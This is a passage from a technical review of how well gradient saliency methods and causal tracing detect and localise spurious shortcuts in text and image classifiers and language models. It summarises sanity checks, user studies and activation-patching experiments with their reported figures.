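Differentiating both sides with respect to α at α = 1 gives g · x = 0. Gradient times input would be close to zero for every word, however much the model relied on it, so small deviations from zero would determine the ranking. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline would rank the words the same way, because the gradients along the path would change in length but not in direction. The two methods did have identical precision on BERT, to two decimal places, in all nine settings. However, the argument is exact only if x includes the position information that BERT adds to each word embedding, and is approximate for the word embedding alone.

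### Randomisation tests

Adebayo and colleagues ran two tests of saliency methods that did not involve planting a shortcut. In the parameter randomisation test, they replaced a trained image network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heat maps before and after. If a method explains what the network learned, its map should change greatly when the parameters are randomised. In the second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could fit only by memorising them, and compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

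Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass, failed the parameter test because its maps barely changed even when every layer was random. The results for gradient times input and integrated gradients depended on the method of comparison. A bird's outline remained visible after many layers had been randomised, but the correlation between the signed scores before and after randomisation fell to zero almost immediately.

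The disagreement over integrated gradients began with an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), which found that random and trained networks produced similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped to invent integrated gradients, defended the method in a note about that paper. They traced the similarity on handwritten digits to two choices in the analysis, which ignored the signs of the scores and included the black pixels. Black pixels make up nearly 80% of a typical image and always score zero against a black baseline. Shared zeros inflate rank correlation, so even two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if they share zeros in half their positions.

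When Sundararajan and Taly excluded the black pixels, the correlation fell from nearly 1 to about 0.4. The remaining correlation arose because integrated gradients multiplies both sets of gradients by the same pixel values. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero. They claimed only that the test had not shown the method to be untrustworthy.

Yona and Greenfeld later questioned the test itself in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021). They pointed out that an image of a digit contains nothing except the digit, so maps for a trained and an untrained network may both correctly highlight it. They designed tasks in which a correct map would differ from an untrained network's map. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed the test on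 these tasks.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a useless method can do very well on the randomisation test. A method does well if its maps from before and after randomisation have little similarity, and maps of pure noise have almost none. They also found that randomising one layer of an image network with residual connections can leave its outputs strongly correlated with the originals, in which case a faithful explanation should not change much. When they blurred image regions in order of saliency score, guided backpropagation predicted the effect on the output better than plain gradients or integrated gradients did.

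The failure on images does not carry over to text. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the parameter test on BERT with SST2, though it averaged its measures over only ten texts. After randomisation, the integrated gradients scores had a median cosine similarity of about zero with the originals. Multiplying gradients by pixel values reproduces an image's outlines, whereas for text, software adds up the products across all the entries of an embedding, and positive and negative terms largely cancel.

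Sarpong and Commey call randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the parameter randomisation test only as a complementary diagnostic. In shortcut research, the test can reveal that a method's scores don't depend on the model, but it cannot show that the method ranks the right word first. Integrated gradients passed the test on BERT but still missed many of the tokens that Bastings and colleagues planted.

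### Large gradients in the wrong place

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption behind Grad-L1 and Grad-L2, that larger gradients mark more relevant features. They ranked the pixels of each image by gradient size and made two new datasets, one keeping only the top k% of pixels and the other only the bottom k%. They then trained a new network on each and calculated

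DiffROAR = accuracy with top pixels − accuracy with bottom pixels.

If the assumption holds, the result is positive. For standard image networks trained on two photograph collections, it was negative whenever k was below 40%, meaning the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful. It was positive for a simpler network on photographs of house numbers and for networks given adversarial training, which uses slightly altered inputs designed to cause errors. However, DiffROAR measures what a newly trained network can learn from the pixels, which may differ from what the original network used.

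A second experiment avoided this problem by controlling which part of each image held the information. Each image had two stacked blocks, in random order. One block held a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the label, and the other held an uninformative square pattern. The networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and blanking the pattern changed almost none of their answers. Yet their gradients highlighted both the digit and the pattern. When the digit was always in the top block, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

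In what Shah and colleagues call feature leakage, the gradient for one image also marks places where the cue appears in other images. They proved that this can occur in an idealised network with one extremely wide hidden layer. On artificial data in which the cue may appear in any of several blocks, the network has a max-margin solution whose gradient is equally large in all of those blocks and zero in blocks that never contain the cue.

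The same problem could affect text, since a network may be sensitive to any position where a cue word could appear. In the BERT tests, the planted tokens appeared at random positions, and replacing an ordinary word with one of them could have changed the answer. Grad-L2 still ranked the planted tokens that were present above the ordinary words, so leakage was not strong enough to hide them. Leakage may have contributed to the weaker LSTM results, but nobody appears to have tested this.

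### Agreement tests on language models

Ding and Koehn used models that predict the next word, which are more like current systems than classifiers are. They trained an LSTM, a QRNN (another recurrent network), and a transformer with 16 layers and 247 million parameters. Their tests used grammatical agreement rather than a planted cue. After "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe", a model that predicts a plural verb should have relied on "companies", not on the singular nouns "U.S." and "Europe". A saliency method passes if the noun it scores highest matches the grammatical number the model predicted. Other examples tested gender in the same way. To exclude influences unrelated to grammar, they replaced each model's final layer with one that predicts only number or gender.

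On the transformer, gradient times input passed in 55% to 78% of cases, depending on the dataset. Integrated gradients passed in 73% to 85% and SmoothGrad in 84% to 99%. The test measures plausibility, because the model could have used a different noun from the one grammar requires. In one example, every method gave the highest score to a singular noun that was not the verb's subject. This passes the test, but it does not show whether the model used that noun.

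Ding and Koehn therefore added two consistency tests. They replaced nouns with similar ones, such as "nun" with "woman", and checked whether the pattern of saliency scores stayed the same. They also trained a smaller model to imitate the original and compared the two models' scores. In the second test, SmoothGrad scores had correlations of 0.57 to 0.69 for the transformer but below 0.15 for the QRNN. However, low consistency between the models is ambiguous evidence about a saliency method, because a smaller model can learn to give the same answers through different computations.

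They left scores based on the size of the gradient, such as Grad-L2, out of their main evaluation because their test requires negative scores for nouns that count against the prediction. In a preliminary comparison, gradient size surprisingly did better than gradient times input on all four datasets with the LSTM, but on only one with the transformer. Bastings and colleagues found the opposite pattern. The two studies don't directly conflict, because the tokens planted by Bastings and colleagues support the predicted label, so a score without a sign is enough to find them. Together, the studies show that the best score depends on both the task and the architecture.

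### How far the ranking transfers

The evidence that Grad-L2 is the best choice for BERT is strong, but only for a narrow range of cases. Bastings and colleagues trained each model once, so small differences between methods could be due to chance, but Grad-L2's lead over gradient times input is large in all nine settings. The range is narrow mostly because the tests used planted tokens such as "zeroa", which have no meaning from pretraining and follow rules that always give the right label in training. An actor's name has many other associations and predicts a review's label only some of the time, so a model may rely on it partially and its gradient may stand out less. The three datasets are also all in English and have only two labels.

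Bastings and colleagues therefore recommend Grad-L2 only for BERT classifiers that take a single text, and advise repeating the protocol for shortcuts based on syntax or word overlap. Their LSTM results are the best reason for caution, because changing the architecture on the same data reversed the ranking of Grad-L2 and gradient times input.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the full protocol on large decoder models, which generate text one token at a time, so it is unknown whether Grad-L2 still performs best on them. The closest study is *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), which planted actors' names in film reviews and found that a score based on attention heads separated shortcuts from other words better than the other attribution methods it tested.

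Most recent evaluations on large models remove words instead. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applied such tests to six models. One test, comprehensiveness, measures how much the model's score for a fixed response falls when researchers remove the k highest-ranked tokens. Another, sufficiency, measures whether those tokens alone are nearly enough to support the response.

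*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) used token removal to compare its own method with plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and several others on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When the answer depended on a single short span of text, several of the older methods were competitive with the new one. On IMDB reviews, where many words express the opinion, they all did much worse than it did. A single-token shortcut is more like the first case. This is mildly encouraging for gradient methods, although the texts in these tests contained no planted cues.

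In removal tests, a text with missing words may also be unlike anything the model saw in training, a problem that planted shortcuts avoid. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* therefore counts an intervention such as masking as valid only if the model was trained on masked texts. The metrics can also mislead when researchers remove words partially, in proportion to their attribution scores. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method may then score better simply because its altered inputs keep more information.

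## Using gradient saliency to find shortcuts not known in advance

Researchers who plant a token know which word a heat map should highlight, but a developer checking a new model usually doesn't know what to look for and has to notice that something in the heat map is wrong. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations are good enough for developers to do this. They imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays.

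### Hidden cues in image models

Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In each case they planted a cue in one class: a text tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. For example, one network sorted hand X-rays into five stages of development, and the tag "MGH" marked the pre-puberty class.

Adebayo and colleagues used a spurious score to confirm that a network relied on its cue. They added the cue to images that lacked it and that the network did not assign to the marked class. The score is the proportion of these images that the network then assigned to the marked class. If adding the tag moves 90 out of 100 X-rays into the pre-puberty class, the score is 0.9. They called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and every cue.

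They then compared heat maps using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. They treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and values above 0.75 as high.

| Measure | Heat maps compared | Desirable value |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection | Spurious network's map of an image with the cue, and an ideal map that marks only the cue | High |
| Cause for concern | Spurious and normal networks' maps of an image without the cue | Low |
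| False alarm | Spurious and normal networks' maps of an image with the cue | Low |

The results for hand X-rays were as follows.

| Cue | Method | Known signal detection | Cause for concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Tag | Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Tag | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Blur | Plain gradient | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
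| Blur | Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Blur | Guided backpropagation | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

All three methods marked the tag fairly well when it was in the image, but none marked the blur. They also marked tags that a network did not rely on. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient maps had a similarity of 0.76 to the ideal map for the tag in normal networks and 0.71 in networks that relied on the tag. A marked tag was therefore poor evidence that the network relied on it.

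The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. A high score, as for guided backpropagation, means that a spurious network's maps of ordinary images look like a normal network's. A low score means only that the two networks' maps differ, and two normal networks trained from different random starting weights might differ as much. A developer who has only one network also can't make this comparison.

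### A study with 200 participants

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half the participants had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible spurious cues.

Participants saw the model's predictions either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: a SmoothGrad heat map, a list of the training images that most influenced a prediction, or the output of TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class depends on a concept such as "hospital tag". TCAV requires example images of the concept, so it can test for a tag only if someone already suspects one. The table gives the median ratings.

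| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Spurious model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who had not been told about the cues, every kind of explanation lowered the spurious model's median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, which is a sign of doubt but not rejection. The influential images lowered the normal model's rating by the same amount. Among people who had been told about the cues, only TCAV users rejected the spurious model.

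Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm a model's reliance on a visible cue that the developer already suspects. To do this with a heat map, the developer must choose an input that contains the cue and explain the model's output for the class linked to that cue.

### Information that people cannot see

People may miss a cue because the explanations contain no trace of it or because they cannot see the trace. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, separated these possibilities by replacing the human reader with a trained classifier. For each of three planted cues, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks on simple images of shapes. They trained the classifier to tell the two kinds apart using explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each. The Explainer Divergence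 Score is the classifier's accuracy on this test, where guessing would score 0.5.

With integrated gradients, the score was between 0.72 and 0.83 on flat shapes and at least 0.98 on three-dimensional ones. On the three-dimensional shapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even for images from other classes that lacked the cue. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign of a shortcut in those heat maps.

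The explanations therefore contained more information than people could see. But the classifier had learned from labelled examples of networks with the same cue. A developer looking for an unknown cue in a single network has no such examples, so the experiment does not give developers a way to find one.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity measures. Heat maps of pure noise scored between 0.96 and 1.00 on all three, although the trained classifier did no better than chance on them. Adebayo and colleagues had reported almost no similarity between random images. The difference probably comes from how the noise was scaled, because the formula for structural similarity includes small constants that make two very faint patterns score as nearly identical. This problem weakens the case based on the heat map scores, but the study with 200 participants did not use those scores.

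### From images to text

Both studies used only images, but some of their lessons should apply to text. Like the hospital tag, an actor's name in a review is visible, and a heat map can mark it. Writing style and word overlap are more like the blur, because they do not belong to any one word. Bastings and colleagues planted words partly because they doubted that a person could work out even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlighted texts.

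A developer must also happen to look at a text that contains the cue. If an actor's name appears in 1% of reviews, a developer who reads 20 random reviews has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of seeing it. This is less of a problem for text, because the same word recurs in many examples. Software can score every word in a dataset, combine the scores for each word, and rank the words in a single list.

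### Frequent words and integrated gradients

Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, compared the words that scored highest on integrated gradients with the words most associated with each label. They measured the association between word w and label y by local mutual information:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log[p(y | w) / p(y)].

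The first factor favours common words. With three equally common labels, a word with p(w, y) = 0.01 that goes with its label half the time has an LMI of about 0.004. A word two hundred times rarer, with p(w, y) = 0.0001, has an LMI of about 0.0001 even if it always goes with its label. The top 5% of words, which Du and colleagues call the head, therefore consists largely of function words, negations, punctuation and numbers. A rare but perfectly predictive name could fall outside it.

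In a BERT classifier trained on MNLI, the highest-scoring word was in the head for 25.3% of training examples, and at least one of the top three words was in the head for 66.0%. On FEVER, a dataset for checking claims against evidence, the figures were 10.8% and 31.4%. Du and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on words in the head. However, function words make up a large share of any English text, so a word chosen at random would often be in the head too. Without a comparison to randomly chosen words, the percentages are weak evidence that the models rely disproportionately on the head.

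The highest-scoring word was in the hypothesis in 76% to 96% of MNLI examples, depending on the label. This does not establish that the model ignores the premise, because Du and colleagues computed gradients only for the classification layers on top of BERT. By that stage, attention heads have already moved information between the two sentences, so the vector at a hypothesis word can also contain information about the premise.

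Du and colleagues also tested their scores by using them in training. They gave each example a shortcut degree, which was high if one of its two top-scoring words was in the head and its word scores changed little after the first pass through the data. They then trained a new model to be less confident on examples with a high shortcut degree. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 77.1% on the hard MNLI examples and from 52.2% to 58.0% on HANS.

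As a control, they assigned the degrees to examples at random. Accuracy on the hard examples fell to 73.7%, which suggests that the real degrees contained useful information. But accuracy on HANS still rose to 55.3%, so about half of that improvement did not depend on identifying the right examples.

### Comparing datasets

A ranked list of influential words mixes shortcuts with words that ought to matter, such as "excellent". In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the two automatically. They scored each word by how much attention BERT gave it when computing its prediction, averaged over a dataset, with a penalty for rare words. They applied the same model to a second dataset for the same task and treated the words whose importance differed most between the datasets as candidate shortcuts.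 For example, "good" should be important in reviews of both films and restaurants, while "Spielberg" should be important only in film reviews.

This comparison also picks out words that are relevant in only one domain, such as "delicious". To remove them, Wang and colleagues replaced each candidate with synonyms and kept it only if the model's accuracy changed enough. In one negative review of a bread container, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction to positive.

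Three annotators then judged whether each word determined the sentiment of the sentences it appeared in. The table gives the proportion of the top 50 words that counted as shortcuts by this test.

| Dataset | Importance alone | After comparing datasets | After the synonym test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 film reviews | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp reviews | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen reviews | 78% | 100% | 100% |

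Replacing attention with integrated gradients gave similar final results, 34% on SST2 and 60% on Yelp. On SST2, a developer would still have to discard about two thirds of the list. The annotators judged only whether a word should matter, not whether the model used it. The synonym test gives some evidence that the model used the word, but the edited review refers to keeping "loaf I made fresh", and a model may respond to that odd wording rather than the missing cue.

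Wang and colleagues also tested their method on a dataset with a known shortcut. Earlier researchers had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from a set of surgeons' and physicians' biographies so that gender would predict profession. Six of the method's top ten words were gendered, including "she" and "Mrs.", and the top 50 included nine of the 12 gendered words that the researchers were looking for.

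The comparison works only if the cue is missing or unhelpful in the other dataset. Ravuru and Srivastava object that this is rarely true when datasets share an annotation procedure. For instance, negation predicts contradiction in both SNLI and MNLI, so comparing the two would make negation look like a relevant feature.

### Tracing a cue to the training examples

*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for finding the cues in training data behind a model's predictions. For each test text, the method finds the training examples that most influenced the prediction, then scores the words in those examples. This can reveal a cue that is absent from the test text. For example, if a tweet classifier associates exclamation marks with toxicity, the method might highlight the "!" in the training example "shut up!"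 when explaining the classifier's prediction for a tweet without one.

They tested it on two known shortcuts in BERT classifiers. Some IMDB reviews contain a rating such as "8/10", and reversing the rating changed the prediction for 34% of test reviews that had one. They counted how often a method's top five words included a number from 1 to 10. For the word overlap shortcut in HANS, they checked whether the top word in an influential training example appeared in both the premise and the hypothesis. They selected influential examples using either a gradient-based estimate or the similarity of BERT's internal representations.

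| Method | Rating found | Overlapping word found |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient on the test text | 64% | not applicable |
| Integrated gradients on the test text | 78% | not applicable |
| Gradient-based influence, then plain gradient | 98% | 38% |
| Similarity, then plain gradient | 84% | 72% |
| Similarity, then integrated gradients | 53% | 81% |
| Random choice | 2% | 17% |

A heat map of a HANS example cannot reveal the word overlap, because every word in the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Training examples provide the contrast, since their hypotheses contain some words that the premises lack. But the method that was best at finding ratings was poor at finding overlap, so a developer who doesn't know the type of cue couldn't tell which method to choose.

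The comparison may also understate how well plain gradients work. Bastings and colleagues note that Pezeshkpour and colleagues scored each word by the mean of its gradient values, a method that had performed poorly on planted tokens in BERT. Grad-L2 might have found the ratings more than 64% of the time without using the training data.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also looked for unreported cues. In a hate-speech dataset, word scores pointed to several punctuation marks and ordinary words. Masking "@" changed 10.5% of predictions on tweets that contained it, and masking "you" changed 13.6%, compared with 1.8% for a random word. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the influential examples often had the form "Is X the same as Y?" When they changed these questions to "Is X different from Y?", only 23% of the answers changed, although all of them should have.

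In a small user study, nine graduate students tried to identify planted adjectives, names or pronouns after seeing ten misclassified reviews. They found 3.7% of the planted words with influential training examples alone, 31.6% with integrated gradients, and 47.0% with the combined method. The students did better than the uninformed participants in the image study, but they knew that the model relied on particular words and could test their guesses by typing new reviews.

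The combined method also needs test examples where the shortcut matters. Every test review in the rating experiment contained a rating. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call the need for a good validation set the biggest caveat to their approach.

### Patterns that a heat map cannot display

A heat map assigns a number to each word, so it cannot represent a rule about relationships between words. *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2022) describes a way to search for such rules in the data. The software learns a grammar, a set of rules for building sentences from smaller parts, without seeing the labels. It uses the grammar to divide each example into a tree of phrases, then ranks the phrases by how much their presence reveals about the label. For sentence pairs, one tree generates both sentences, so a single rule can represent a change from "man" in the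 premise to "woman" in the hypothesis.

In IMDB, the grammar put actors' and directors' names into a single category. A group including Steven Seagal and Uwe Boll appeared in 174 training examples, 95.5% of them negative. Another group, including James Stewart and Walter Matthau, appeared in 751, 88.6% of them positive. The grammar also covered many forms of rating, including "my grade: F". A list of single words would have split these patterns across many entries.

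In SNLI, 91.1% of the pairs that replaced the subject with an opposite, such as "man" with "woman", were contradictions. Friedman and colleagues wrote new examples to test whether BERT used patterns like this. In one, the premise describes two black dogs on a beach, and the hypothesis describes them playing with a white ball. The correct label is neutral, because "black" and "white" describe different things. BERT wrongly predicted contradiction for at least one example in 71.1% of the sets built this way.

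They also compared the grammar with integrated gradients on two SNLI examples that BERT had misclassified. The heat maps highlighted individual words, while the grammar identified an added or deleted prepositional phrase. Removing that phrase corrected both predictions. Two examples are too few to measure how often the grammar outperforms integrated gradients.

The grammar is slow on long sentence pairs, so Friedman and colleagues had to exclude the roughly 20% of SNLI pairs whose sentence lengths multiplied to 225 or more, such as two 15-word sentences.

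### Tracking attributions during training

*Reasoning Stabilization Point* (Dhayalkar, 2026) proposes monitoring how word scores change during training. After each epoch, or pass through the training data, the method scores the words of the same 500 texts using gradient times input and ranks the words in each text by the absolute value of their scores. The drift Dₜ is 1 minus the rank correlation between the scores from epochs t − 1 and t, averaged over the texts. The stabilization point is the first epoch at which the average of Dₜ and Dₜ₊₁ is no higher than the median drift for the whole run.

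Dhayalkar trained two small models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, on two tasks for five epochs each. The stabilization point was epoch 3 in every run, with or without a planted shortcut. This follows from the definition whenever drift falls steadily, so it isn't evidence of a regularity in how models learn. Five epochs give four drift values, such as 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 for epochs 2 to 5. Their median is the average of the middle two, 0.35. The average for epochs 2 and 3 is 0.5, which is above the median, while the average for epochs 3 and 4 is exactly 0.35. Any other steadily falling values would also give epoch 3.

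In the shortcut experiment, Dhayalkar added a label-indicating token to 80% of the training texts. The token's share of the total score peaked near epoch 3, while accuracy on clean texts stayed high. This measurement tracks the shortcut, but it requires knowing the token. Drift alone cannot show whether a model has settled on a shortcut or on the intended solution. Dhayalkar recommends using stable scores to decide when to stop training, whereas Du and colleagues treat scores that settle after the first epoch as a sign of a shortcut.

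*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) divides training into ten stages and estimates how much each contributes to a model's use of a spurious feature. Retraining without the stages that contributed most reduced the model's tendency to predict that feature. This method also needs someone to name the feature first.

### Automating the search

Language models can help propose cues, but existing systems differ in whether they use attributions. Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK has a language model suggest cues from raw text, without word scores. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) uses attributions to guide changes to the input, linking saliency to a behavioural test.

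*Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025), a study of models that combine images and text, still relied on people to read the heat maps. The researchers looked at five random training images per category and judged whether each highlighted attribute belonged to the main object, consulting Wikipedia and ChatGPT. A cue present in 5% of a category's images would be missing from all five sampled images about 77% of the time.

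## How causal tracing works

Gradient saliency can identify a word that affects a model's answer, but not the parts of the network that carry the word's influence. To test those parts with causal tracing, researchers run the model on two inputs, copy an activation from one run into the other, and measure the change in the output. Suppose a classifier uses a certain actor's name as a shortcut for labeling reviews negative. Researchers run it on a review with a neutral name, but replace one attention head's activation with its activation from a run with the shortcut name. If the classification becomes more negative, that head can pass on some of the name's influence.

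### Mediation analysis

Causal tracing adapts causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. In an example from Judea Pearl, a drug gives some patients a headache, and the aspirin they take for it also affects their illness. The drug's total effect on the illness includes a direct effect and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is the mediator.

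Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied this analysis to gender bias in language models. Their mediators were attention heads and neurons, meaning single entries in the model's running vectors. For the prompt "The nurse said that", they measured bias by the ratio

y = p("he") / p("she").

The model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so their ratio, y, was about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, which raised y to about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in y, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

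To separate the routes, let y(a, b) be the ratio when the prompt contains word a but the mediator has the value it would take with word b. The three effects are then:

total effect = y(man, man) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

direct effect = y(man, nurse) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

indirect effect = y(nurse, man) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

The direct effect is the change in output when the prompt changes but the mediator keeps its old value, and the indirect effect is the change in output when only the mediator changes.

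### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues used prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" to study attention heads. They compared the probabilities of "was screaming", which would make "she" the farmer, and "was caring", which would make "she" the nurse. They then changed "she" to "he" and measured the indirect effect through each head's attention weights.

The effects were sparse. In the smallest GPT-2, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads had as large an effect as intervening on all of them. The other 134 heads may still have mattered, since many heads reduced the overall effect and some of the remaining contributions may have cancelled out.

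The effects of heads were also roughly additive. Across the GPT-2 models, the sum of the heads' separate effects differed from their joint effect by 0.7% to 11.3%. The total effect was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which need not be true in a nonlinear model.

About 4% of the neurons in the smallest GPT-2 were enough to match the effect of all of them. But the neurons' separate effects added up to only 4.0, compared with a joint effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that the neurons work synergistically. Part of the gap may come from measuring effects as a ratio of probabilities, because changes that add in the logit difference multiply in that ratio. If small effects totalling 4.0 combined in this way, their joint effect would be about e⁴ − 1, or 54.

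A GPT-2 model with random parameters had a total effect of just 0.12 on the same prompts, so the bias came from training. Attention heads showed similar patterns in two other models that generate text from left to right. In BERT, the results depended on how the researchers scored continuations that were several words long.

### Clean, corrupted and restored runs

The best-known version of the method comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, who wanted to find where GPT-2 XL, a version with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they used three runs:

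1. **Clean run.** The model reads the prompt and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save its activations.
2. **Corrupted run.** They add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so the model loses much of the information about it.
3. **Restored run.** They add the same noise but replace one activation with its value from the clean run. The model then computes everything after that point as usual.

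Writing P for the probability of the correct answer, the effects are:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 factual statements that the model completed correctly, using ten samples of noise for each prompt. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and about 8.5% in the corrupted ones, for an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The table shows how much of this drop they could recover.

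| What they restored | Position | Peak average indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| One running vector, at layer 15 | Last token of the subject | 8.7 points |
| MLP outputs in ten adjacent layers | Last token of the subject | 6.6 points |
| Attention outputs in ten adjacent layers | Last token of the subject | 1.6 points |
| Attention outputs in ten adjacent layers | Last token of the prompt | About 8 points |

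Restoring one vector in the middle of the network therefore recovered almost half of the total effect. Indirect effects at different layers overlap because a running vector already contains what earlier layers added to it, so adding them together does not give the total effect.

In another test, Meng and colleagues restored a running vector but kept the later MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it, so the early vectors depended on the middle MLPs to influence the answer. Keeping the attention outputs corrupted instead did not cause this loss. They propose that the middle MLPs recall information about the subject and that attention later copies it to the end of the prompt. Whether a fact is stored where the trace peaks is a separate question.

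Some names also differ from the averages. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", not the last word of the name, so a search for a name shortcut should include every token in the name.

The overall pattern was similar in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, used the same noise method on the 35-billion-parameter Aya-23 and found that it recalled capital cities in similar layers whichever language the prompt was in.

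Meng and colleagues called their noise-based method causal tracing, but researchers also use the term for copying activations between runs in general. Because of this ambiguity, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends the term "activation patching" instead. Below, "causal tracing" has the broader meaning.

### A shortcut example

Suppose a film-review classifier has learned to associate a certain actor's name with negative reviews. Researchers take a lukewarm review that contains the name and make a copy that replaces it with a neutral name of the same length in tokens. They run the classifier on both versions, then run it on the copy again, this time giving one attention head the activation it had on the original review. The numbers in the table are invented.

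| Run | Probability of "negative" | Logit difference, "negative" minus "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut name | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Neutral name | 0.30 | −0.85 |
| Neutral name, with one head's activation from the first run | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The total effect of the name is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. The indirect effect through the head is 0.65 − 0.30 = 0.35, or 70% of the total. On the logit scale, the indirect effect is 1.47 out of 2.23, or 66%.

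The run with the shortcut name is the "clean" one, even though its answer may be wrong, because it shows the behaviour the researchers want to explain. The rest of the review is identical in both runs, so a head that responds only to the reviewer's opinion should have the same activation in both, and copying that activation between runs should have no effect.

Another head might also recover 70% by itself, either because the two heads carry the same information or because one passes it to the other. The first head's 70% therefore does not mean that the other heads account for only 30%.

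### Noise or a counterfactual input

Random noise is convenient because it doesn't require a second text, but the results depend on the strength of the noise. Meng and colleagues used noise with three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. With noise of one standard deviation, the total effect was too small to measure indirect effects reliably. Schut and colleagues had to use stronger noise for some languages.

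Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared corrupting prompts with noise to replacing part of the text, such as changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in". On 145 pairs of factual prompts, noise produced a clear peak in the MLPs of GPT-2 XL around layer 16, two to five times higher than the weak peak from replacement. In some arithmetic tasks with GPT-J, replacement produced the sharper peak.

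They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal computation as well as removing information. Their evidence comes from a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied in the smallest GPT-2 (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022). Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should predict "Mary". Some attention heads, called name movers, copy the correct name to the output. On ordinary prompts, they gave that name 58% of their attention on average.

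Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the correct answer. The name mover heads then attended to "John" as they had to "Mary". When the researchers added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads put 26% of their attention on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the activations of the heads that guide the name movers recovered the whole logit difference after replacement, but only about half of it after noise.

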